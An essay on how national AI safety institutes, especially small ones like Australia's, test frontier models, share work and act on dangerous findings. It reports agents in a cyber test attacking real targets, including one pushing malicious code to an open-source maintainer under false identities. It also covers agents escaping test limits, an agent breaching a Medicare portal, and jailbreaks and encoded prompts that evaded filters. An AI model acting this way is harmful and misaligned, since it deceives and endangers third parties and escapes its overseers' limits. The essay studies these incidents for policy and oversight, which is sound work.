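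The product may also change after the test. A developer can add a web browser, a memory or access to the user's email, and each of these gives the same model new ways to cause harm. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, using realistic environments and looking at how the system arrives at an outcome. That approach is better suited to a product that people already use, but testing has to start again whenever the product changes, and a team of ten cannot keep up with every update from every developer.

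Some harms emerge only across many conversations or from interactions between AI agents. For example, it would be a serious loss if ten million students stopped learning to write because AI helped with their essays, even though helping any one of them is harmless. Australia's institute is studying interactions between agents with the Gradient Institute. A standard evaluation tests one model in one sandbox, so it is almost certain to miss both kinds of harm.

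### What a positive result is worth

The case for testing is that a single success proves a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company, while no number of failures can prove that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful task as a lower bound on the model's ability. Most of the reasons to doubt a failure do not apply to a success. If the elicitation was poor, the model's real ability is even greater, and noticing that it is in a test isn't enough to let a model complete a hard attack.

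Positive findings can also be wrong. A model that cheats may appear to have a skill it never used, and a mistake in the setup may make a task too easy, as it did to some extent in Zero Energy. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Testers can investigate these possibilities by reading the logs, correcting the setup and running the test again, but they have no equivalent way to rule out that someone will later find a better prompt.

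Evaluations can be useful even when no single score is reliable. If a test underestimates every model by a similar amount, the difference between this year's models and last year's still shows roughly how fast they are improving. Between April and December 2026, the hardest cyber range that a model had solved in the AI Security Institute's tests went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one. Any government can plan around that change, even if it doubts the details of both tests. By the end of 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, so it has a series of results that a new institute could not match for years.

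Trends also show how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The revised doubling time and the work on token caps are reasons not to read such trends too precisely.

### Agents under test that acted on real people

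Testing can cause harm. In July 2026, during a routine cyber test at AISI, some agents began to act against people and organisations on the live internet. AISI disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* and was unusually frank about its own mistakes.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

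Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misbehaviour, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, a kind of interaction that tests of single models tend to miss.

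AISI says the agents acted this way because they were trying to complete the task. Some instructions contained errors that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to avoid real people. That explains part of the behaviour, but in some runs agents did the same thing even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI still does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

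Either answer is worrying. If an agent knew it was dealing with a real person, it deceived someone to finish an exercise. If it thought the person was part of the test, then a model can harm real people while treating the situation as a game, and better behaviour in tests it believes to be real would not prevent that. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, since AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. The incident therefore mainly shows what happens when testers rely on a model to stay within limits that nobody has enforced, and it is little evidence of how well sandboxes hold.

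The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, but AISI detected it late because it relied on general network monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. The institute acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as newer ones became more capable.

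AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reviewed the design of its tests and their environments. Several of its teams had worked on this, with support from the NCSC. AISI also planned an outside review by the nonprofit METR.

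The incident also led to new research. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation is a better way to study this behaviour because nobody outside the laboratory can get hurt, but it also gives the model more chances to detect that the setting is simulated.

### The cost of testing safely with twenty people

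Other governments have since published advice for testers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported on voluntary guidance from two American security agencies in October and called it the federal government's most detailed so far on securing test environments. In November the Australian government's cyber security website published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where agents can run code or use networks, or where testers have reduced a model's safeguards.

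The Australian guidance tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions. It advises giving the agent as few permissions as possible, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to control an agent, a warning that the events of July strongly support.

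Most of this takes care rather than money, and a small institute can do it. Monitoring is harder. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time staff, allowing for leave and illness. That would be half of the ten or so testers Australia's institute might have. Automated monitoring reduces the burden, but someone still has to answer the alarm at night and know whether to stop the test. AISI had a security team to do this and could assign several other teams to the repairs. In an institute of twenty, the same few people would have to contain the incident, investigate it, contact those affected and brief the minister, while all their other testing stopped.

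A sensible rule for a small team would be to run risky agents only while someone is watching. The fastest Zero Energy run took a little over five hours and would fit into a working day, but slower ones might not. The team could also keep agents off the internet and supply a copy of the tools and websites they need, or ask an agency such as the Australian Signals Directorate to host the most dangerous tests. Each precaution makes the test less realistic. An agent that cannot download a missing tool may fail for that reason alone, which would make the result less informative.

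## How small institutes share the work

In 2025 Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office jointly ran a set of hacking tests. The American center had written the code for one of the two test sets, Britain supplied the statistical software, and institutes in Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. An institute of twenty people would have struggled to do all this alone. Small institutes also stretch their resources by specialising, signing agreements with each other, and leaving some of the work to universities, non-profits and contractors.

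### The network under its new name

Most joint testing happens through the international network formed in 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a change of mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

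The network's first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for evaluators who use existing tests and let software, often another AI model, mark the answers. One of its more useful rules is that testers comparing models should always mark them in the same way, but may need to prompt each one differently to see its best performance.

The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out the tests governments care about most, which are those of agents, safeguards and human uplift, though the members plan to work on agents next. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, which is probably what a small institute most needs to know.

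### The joint tests, one by one

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Britain, Singapore, United States | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Leaks and fraud by agents, July 2025 | The same nine, led by Singapore | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
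| Hacking by agents, July 2025 | Britain, Australia and the EU, with three others analysing | Two, unnamed and open-weight | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each |
| Data leaks by agents, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | 12 tasks, ten attempts at each in each country |

The nine members are all of the present ones except the United States.

The pilot showed that differences in how institutes run a test can change a model's score. Three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Llama first scored 89.9% in Singapore and 96.4% in the United States. The teams exchanged code, read each other's logs and found that their software extracted the model's final answer differently and allowed it different amounts of space to reason.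 After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the differences in method were deliberate. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions. Anyone who saw only the scores could easily have thought they came from two different models.

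The second exercise examined whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Unexpectedly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in most other languages.

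The exercise also used an AI model as a judge, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Across the languages, its most common mistakes were on answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. Translation caused other problems. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

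The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. For the part on leaks and fraud, testers gave two models simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password. The languages were the same as in the second exercise, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay.

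*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. These rates reflect incompetence as well as danger, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Some tools broke because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

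The Farsi results show why it helps to have people who know the language. One model scored about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canada's team investigated and concluded that this was because the model was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

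In the hacking part, the choice of benchmark affected success far more than changes to the prompts or tools did. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. This may not conflict with the British institute's later warnings about low limits, because these models were weaker and wasted many of their tokens. The test environment was also unreliable. A keyword search found signs of faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse at more random settings, naming Model E in its analysis and Model F in its summary.

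Repeating the tasks was valuable because one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark. The results on languages, leaks and fraud came from a single run of each model in each language, so small differences between languages in those exercises deserve little weight.

Singapore and South Korea learned from these problems. In June 2026 they tested how agents handle private information in ordinary office work, and scored correctness separately from safety. In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asked for confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but had a data-handling failure in every run.

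The two institutes agreed on the tasks and criteria, but each built its own test system. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much the scores varied. On Singapore's six tasks, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore but only 35% in South Korea. Nearly all of that gap was in correctness, since the model was fully safe in 100% and 98% of runs. For the other five combinations of model and task set, the two countries' scores for correctness and safety combined were within five points of each other, though some of the separate scores differed by more. The replication therefore worked better than the paper suggests, at least for the finding that this model was safer than its rivals on Singapore's tasks.

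So far, the network has been more useful for training testers than for warning governments. Its methods have improved since the pilot, but none of the reports describes a test of an unreleased model, and participants in the two largest exercises treated the results as secondary to working out how to test.

### Australia's partners

Australia took part in these exercises before it had an institute. For the language tests, it relied on researchers from Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia also ran the Mandarin prompts independently to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

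Australia's institute now has agreements with its Canadian and British counterparts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is from 5 March, and the British agreement followed on 25 May, although Charlton dated both to May 2026. Under both, the institutes are to exchange information about AI risks and testing methods and do joint research. Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks* reports that the British agreement also prepares for staff exchanges.

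These agreements can give Australia knowledge, but probably not access to unreleased models. The British institute gets those models on terms agreed with developers and is unlikely to be free to pass them on. It could share its conclusions, although the most sensitive ones need a secure route. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October, they agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Australia is also in the Five Eyes and could plausibly get the same arrangement. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France, Kenya and the European Union are not, so the most useful warnings may never reach six of the network's ten members.

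At home, Australia's institute and the Gradient Institute are developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers recognise the risks of interacting agents. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, which can jam even when every driver obeys the rules. These risks are a sensible subject for a small institute because researchers can study much of the problem with models that anyone can download.

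In July Charlton expected results before the end of the year from CSIRO's alignment project, which the institute and British partners support. Alignment is a much more crowded field, since the leading AI companies and the British institute also work on it, so Australia's contribution will be harder to notice. Charlton's better argument for the project was that Australia needs its own people who understand AI systems.

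Outside partners can also write tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by AI companies themselves. It would make sense for a small institute to keep tests that involve classified knowledge inside government, hire a security company to build a simulated network, and give a university a grant to write tasks in a local language. AI companies know their own models best, but they have a conflict of interest, and a contractor that also works for them may have one too. The institute still needs someone who can judge the quality of the work it paid for.

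### What a small country can add

The joint exercises provide some evidence for specialisation. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada's work on Farsi and Cantonese changed how the results should be read. Large institutes could hire speakers of these languages, but they have little reason to prioritise doing so.

This argument applies less to Australia than to Kenya or Singapore, because developers test most in English. Australia has a better opportunity in law and infrastructure. An Australian team could test whether a chatbot gives tenants correct advice about the law in each state, or whether an agent can break into a copy of the software that runs an Australian power grid. The British institute is unlikely to build either test. The results would be useful to Australian regulators and grid operators even if no developer read them.

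However, if institutes specialise and only Singapore tests for data leaks, nobody will catch its mistakes the way the British and American teams did in the pilot. Specialisation also leaves every country dependent on the others for the subjects it gave up. A small institute could protect itself by repeating a few of its partners' most important tests. With ten testers, that might mean one or two a year.

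National specialities also don't remove the need for general testing. A model can help with a biological weapon about as well in Australia as in the UK, and Australia needs to know about that ability whether or not it has any special expertise.

### Many testers or one

The first argument against having many small institutes is that they duplicate work. If ten of them separately build a test of whether a model can plan a cyber-attack, nine have spent money that could have gone on other tests. The quality of their work will also vary. If the three institutes in the pilot had published their first mathematics scores separately, a government might have spent weeks trying to explain a difference in scores that came from the software.

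Each tester with early access also adds a place where a model or a secret could leak. If ten institutes each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. Developers would also have to handle ten sets of questions, contracts and security rules, perhaps in the few weeks before a launch. They may choose one tester and ignore the rest. Some companies told CFG in 2024 that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work.

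Most of these objections apply to unreleased models. They are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can test without burdening the developer or risking a leak of secrets.

Replication is the strongest argument for having many testers. The teams in the pilot found the faults in their software only because three of them had run the same test. Repeating a test is wasteful when nobody compares the results, but ten institutes that share their logs can correct each other. They need to build some of their systems separately, as Singapore and South Korea did, because institutes that use the same software also share its faults.

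Having several testers should also make the world less dependent on one government. If a minister tells one institute to drop a subject or stop publishing, an institute elsewhere can carry on. This protection is weaker for the best closed models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from Britain, and it could have made the same request about every other foreign institute. The Straits Times reported the reversal of that request in October as a softer American stance on international safety work, but the same administration or a later one could harden it again.

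A shared testing body would avoid much of the duplication. CFG suggested that a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory that European governments fund together, might test models better than the EU's AI Office. Pooling budgets would help, but the total would still be small. Australia, Canada and Singapore together spend about US$20 million a year, less than a quarter of what Britain spends. Under the staffing assumptions used earlier for Australia, that would pay for about 80 people. A team of that size could watch risky tests around the clock and keep several specialists in each subject, which none of the three can easily do now.

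Governments wanted their own testers largely because testing can involve secrets. They are unlikely to give classified knowledge about weapons to a shared organisation with staff from a dozen countries. Ministers also want advisers who answer to them and know their country's laws. France founded its own institute in 2025 even though the AI Office already served the whole EU.

The balance is different in Africa, where the proposed continental institute would replace very little and could hire speakers of many languages that no existing institute covers. It would use scarce specialists better than a dozen national offices with three people each.

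For countries that already have institutes, a shared laboratory looks more promising than a merger. Several governments could pay for simulated networks, secure computers and a team to monitor the tests, while each kept its own staff to choose what to test and advise its ministers. Each government could still run its classified tests at home. But the laboratory would need a host country, and the other members would have to trust that country's government not to decide which models they could test there.

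## What happens after a test finds a danger

An institute that finds something dangerous in a model can tell the developer, its own ministers and security agencies, a regulator or the public. It usually tells the developer first, and the developer then decides what to do unless a regulator can overrule it. Few governments have a regulator with that power over frontier models.

### Private reports to developers

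Testers report faults privately so that the developer can fix them before attackers learn about them. The best-documented case, from July 2025, concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the American center found two new security flaws in the product. The testers got past other protections that had seemed to make the flaws harmless by also hijacking the agent itself. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

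The British institute examined the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its rules, and retraining its filters. Anthropic described a similar case in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters did not detect them, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method.

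These are the companies' own accounts, and companies are more likely to write about faults they fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but that figure, which comes from its parent department's annual report, doesn't show how many the developers fixed. There seems to be no public case of a developer refusing to fix something a government institute had reported. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the institute has usually promised confidentiality and the company has no reason to publicise a refusal.

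Some problems also persist after repeated fixes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Developers were evidently improving their safeguards, because finding a jailbreak had become much harder for some models. In one comparison, it took experts hours instead of minutes.

A dangerous ability is harder to deal with than a fault. OpenAI could repair two flaws in a day because fixing them took nothing useful away from the product. But the skills that let a model break into a hardened network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Zero Energy test, also make it good at ordinary programming. The developer can add filters, limit the model to vetted customers, try to train the ability away or delay the release, but most of these options lose it money or users. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, and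 it was still on public sale after the British result. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the safeguards hold, which a test can help establish, and on how much risk the public should bear, which is a political decision.

### Warning everyone else

Ministers and security agencies can warn the public even if the developer does nothing, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did after Zero Energy. A warning is often the only useful response to an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model once its weights are public. Warnings take time to work, since thousands of organisations have to improve their own defences.

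Existing regulators can help when the danger arises in a field they already supervise. If an institute found that a model gave hospitals wrong drug doses, for example, a health regulator could restrict its use there. But the regulator's powers may not extend to the company that made the model, which could go on selling it to everyone else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes this problem in Britain, where many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Developers there can also pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to identify a risk or prevent it.

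Publishing a finding lets customers and other researchers respond to it. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A company choosing a model could use that result even if DeepSeek changed nothing. But the result was easier for an American agency to publish than the same finding about an American developer would have been.

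A tester may also need the company's permission to publish. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusion. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Commons committee on business and science, raised the redactions with the prime minister, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

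Governments can also use their buying power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British institute help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI systems in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. A developer could then lose a contract because of a poor evaluation, without any new regulator. The institute would need a wider mandate for this, and the developer could still sell the same model to other buyers.

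### The Medicare breach

Australia's plan for an AI regulator followed an accident that no institute had detected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

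OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually puts on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried the Medicare site and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it took both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or login details. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

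The news took three months to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. The table uses Australian dates, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date of the breach in American time, 18 June.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government |
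| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox |
| 11 to about 19 September | About 8 days | Services Australia checked the report before the institute and the prime minister's office heard of it |

OpenAI found the June breach only because of a different accident, and Australia might otherwise never have learned of it. In July, several of the company's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then searched through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Medicare case.

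A legal duty to report incidents would have made little difference in the first 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To notice incidents, it needs to watch its agents while they work. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

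A reporting deadline could have helped most during the next 29 days. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

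The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. But Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered a briefing. A reporting law would have fixed this only if it also gave companies someone to call who would recognise the importance of the message.

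Australia's institute played no part in finding the breach and was among the last to hear of it. A better-funded institute might not have found it either, because the harm happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating its own agents, and an institute that receives a model shortly before release doesn't see that work. The institute could have helped once the email arrived, because it employs people who understand how agents behave. Instead, a health payments agency spent most of the first week working out by itself whether the report was real.

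### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia's parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before it knew about the Medicare breach. On 12 October the committee sent early advice to Albanese. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. Experts inside a company could have seen the breach in August, or perhaps in June. The case for the access condition is weaker, because companies can avoid it by training their models elsewhere.

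The AI inquiry's letter led to a dispute about independence. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter, as well as one senator's concern about interference. An institute inside a government department is at least as exposed to that kind of pressure, and it has no opposition senators who could object.

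On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. These ask officials only to consider deadlines for reporting misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving agents, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they include no reporting rule or start date. The same day, Albanese announced mandatory safety and security protections and a new AI safety regulator, which the institute would advise. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so for now a company in OpenAI's position would have no new duty to report sooner.

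The committee published its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supported an AI safety regulator, which the prime minister had already announced, and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The main safety recommendations in that account concern the regulator and parliament, not the institute.

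That leaves the relationship between the institute and the regulator mostly undefined. Suppose the institute finds that a model can break into Australian hospitals and the developer disagrees. The legislation would have to settle whether the institute must tell the regulator, whether the regulator must respond, and whether the institute could publish its finding if the regulator did nothing. If the law leaves all this to informal cooperation, the regulator could hear about a danger as late as the institute heard about the Medicare breach.

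### What British MPs found missing

The British institute has no regulator to act on its findings. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness said the government had first built up its technical ability through the institute and would then move quickly to regulate where things were going wrong. That order was reasonable in 2023, when officials knew little about the technology. Three years later, Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI safety.

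MPs had become impatient by September 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October Byrne's committee opened an inquiry, hearing first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind came next, and the institute appeared last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

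The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. The committee praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Four of the ten gaps identified in the report relate most directly to what happens after a test finds a danger.

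- **Access.** A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part in testing.
- **Independent verification.** Nobody has to check a company's claims about safety. The institute tests what it can, but a company may release a model on the strength of its own tests alone.
- **Incident reporting.** A developer has no general duty to tell the government when its model does something dangerous. British officials could wait as long as Australia's did for news of a similar breach.
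- **The power to stop.** The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model because the institute has found it dangerous. It can ask the company to wait, or warn the public.

The power to stop a release matters most to the institute, since the other three mainly improve what it knows. All four work better together. Without access, a government using that power would have to rely on rumour or the company's own statements. If it had only access, it might know exactly what was wrong and be unable to prevent the release.

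The committee also found too few controls on how companies train and use models before release, which is when the Medicare breach happened. It wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. There is also no agreed definition of acceptable harm. The committee wrote that the government, accountable to parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. Testers can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

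The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, so a formal response is not due until January 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, gave a partial answer before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He read out two passages from a letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to him the day before. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

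Burnham then set out four principles. People should keep control of AI systems and be able to tell when one is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should serve good purposes, which Burnham took to mean giving models to "good actors" and keeping them from bad ones. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented human control as a principle for all nations to adopt, and Burnham plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

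These principles cover incident reporting and independent verification but not a legal right of access or a power to stop a release. They also have no legal force. Burnham called them the start of a conversation, and it makes some sense to begin internationally, since most of the leading developers are outside Britain. But a global agreement may take years, and in the meantime Britain could require companies that sell there to report incidents.

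An institute's advice can become public quickly when the head of government wants to hear it. The letter arrived on a Sunday, and Burnham read from it in public and published it the next day. A prime minister with less interest in the subject could have left it unanswered. The letter was probably not the only cause of the announcement. Burnham said he had also been talking to other leaders and to AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

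### Three ways to connect testing and enforcement

| Arrangement | Example | Who acts on a dangerous finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester with no regulator | Britain | The developer, if it agrees | Nobody can overrule the developer |
| A tester beside a regulator | Australia's proposal | The regulator, on the institute's advice | A finding can stall between the two bodies |
| Testing inside the regulator | EU AI Office | The office itself | Companies may volunteer less |

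The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any member of the international network. Under the AI Act, it supervises general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model's ordinary interface or its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

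The developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. It is less clear how far these rules would cover a case like the Medicare breach, because the Act applies mainly to models on the European market and OpenAI was using this agent internally. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how the office will use them against a developer that resists. Even this arrangement keeps science partly separate from enforcement, since a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a risk it has missed.

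The United States has no permanent regulator for frontier models, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it could order two of them off the market. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator inside that department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before an advanced model's release, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by 4 December. Since the American center is already part of the Commerce Department, any of them would put testing and enforcement in the same department, though not necessarily in the same office.

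### Whether testers should enforce

One argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that developers may tell a friendly tester things they would keep from one that could fine them. Developers may still hold back if a separate institute works closely with a regulator. If Australia's institute passes on everything it hears, developers will treat talking to it as talking to the regulator, but if the institute passes on nothing, the regulator loses its main source of technical advice. A sensible rule might require the institute to report serious dangers but stop the regulator from using what a company volunteered as evidence for a fine.

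Speed is another reason. To report a flaw, testers only have to show the developer how to reproduce it, and in the ChatGPT Agent case the developer fixed it within a day. A regulator that orders a change must let the company respond and must be ready to defend its decision in court. Testers who know that lawyers will attack their results may also spend weeks making them defensible, which can take up most of the time they have with a model before release.

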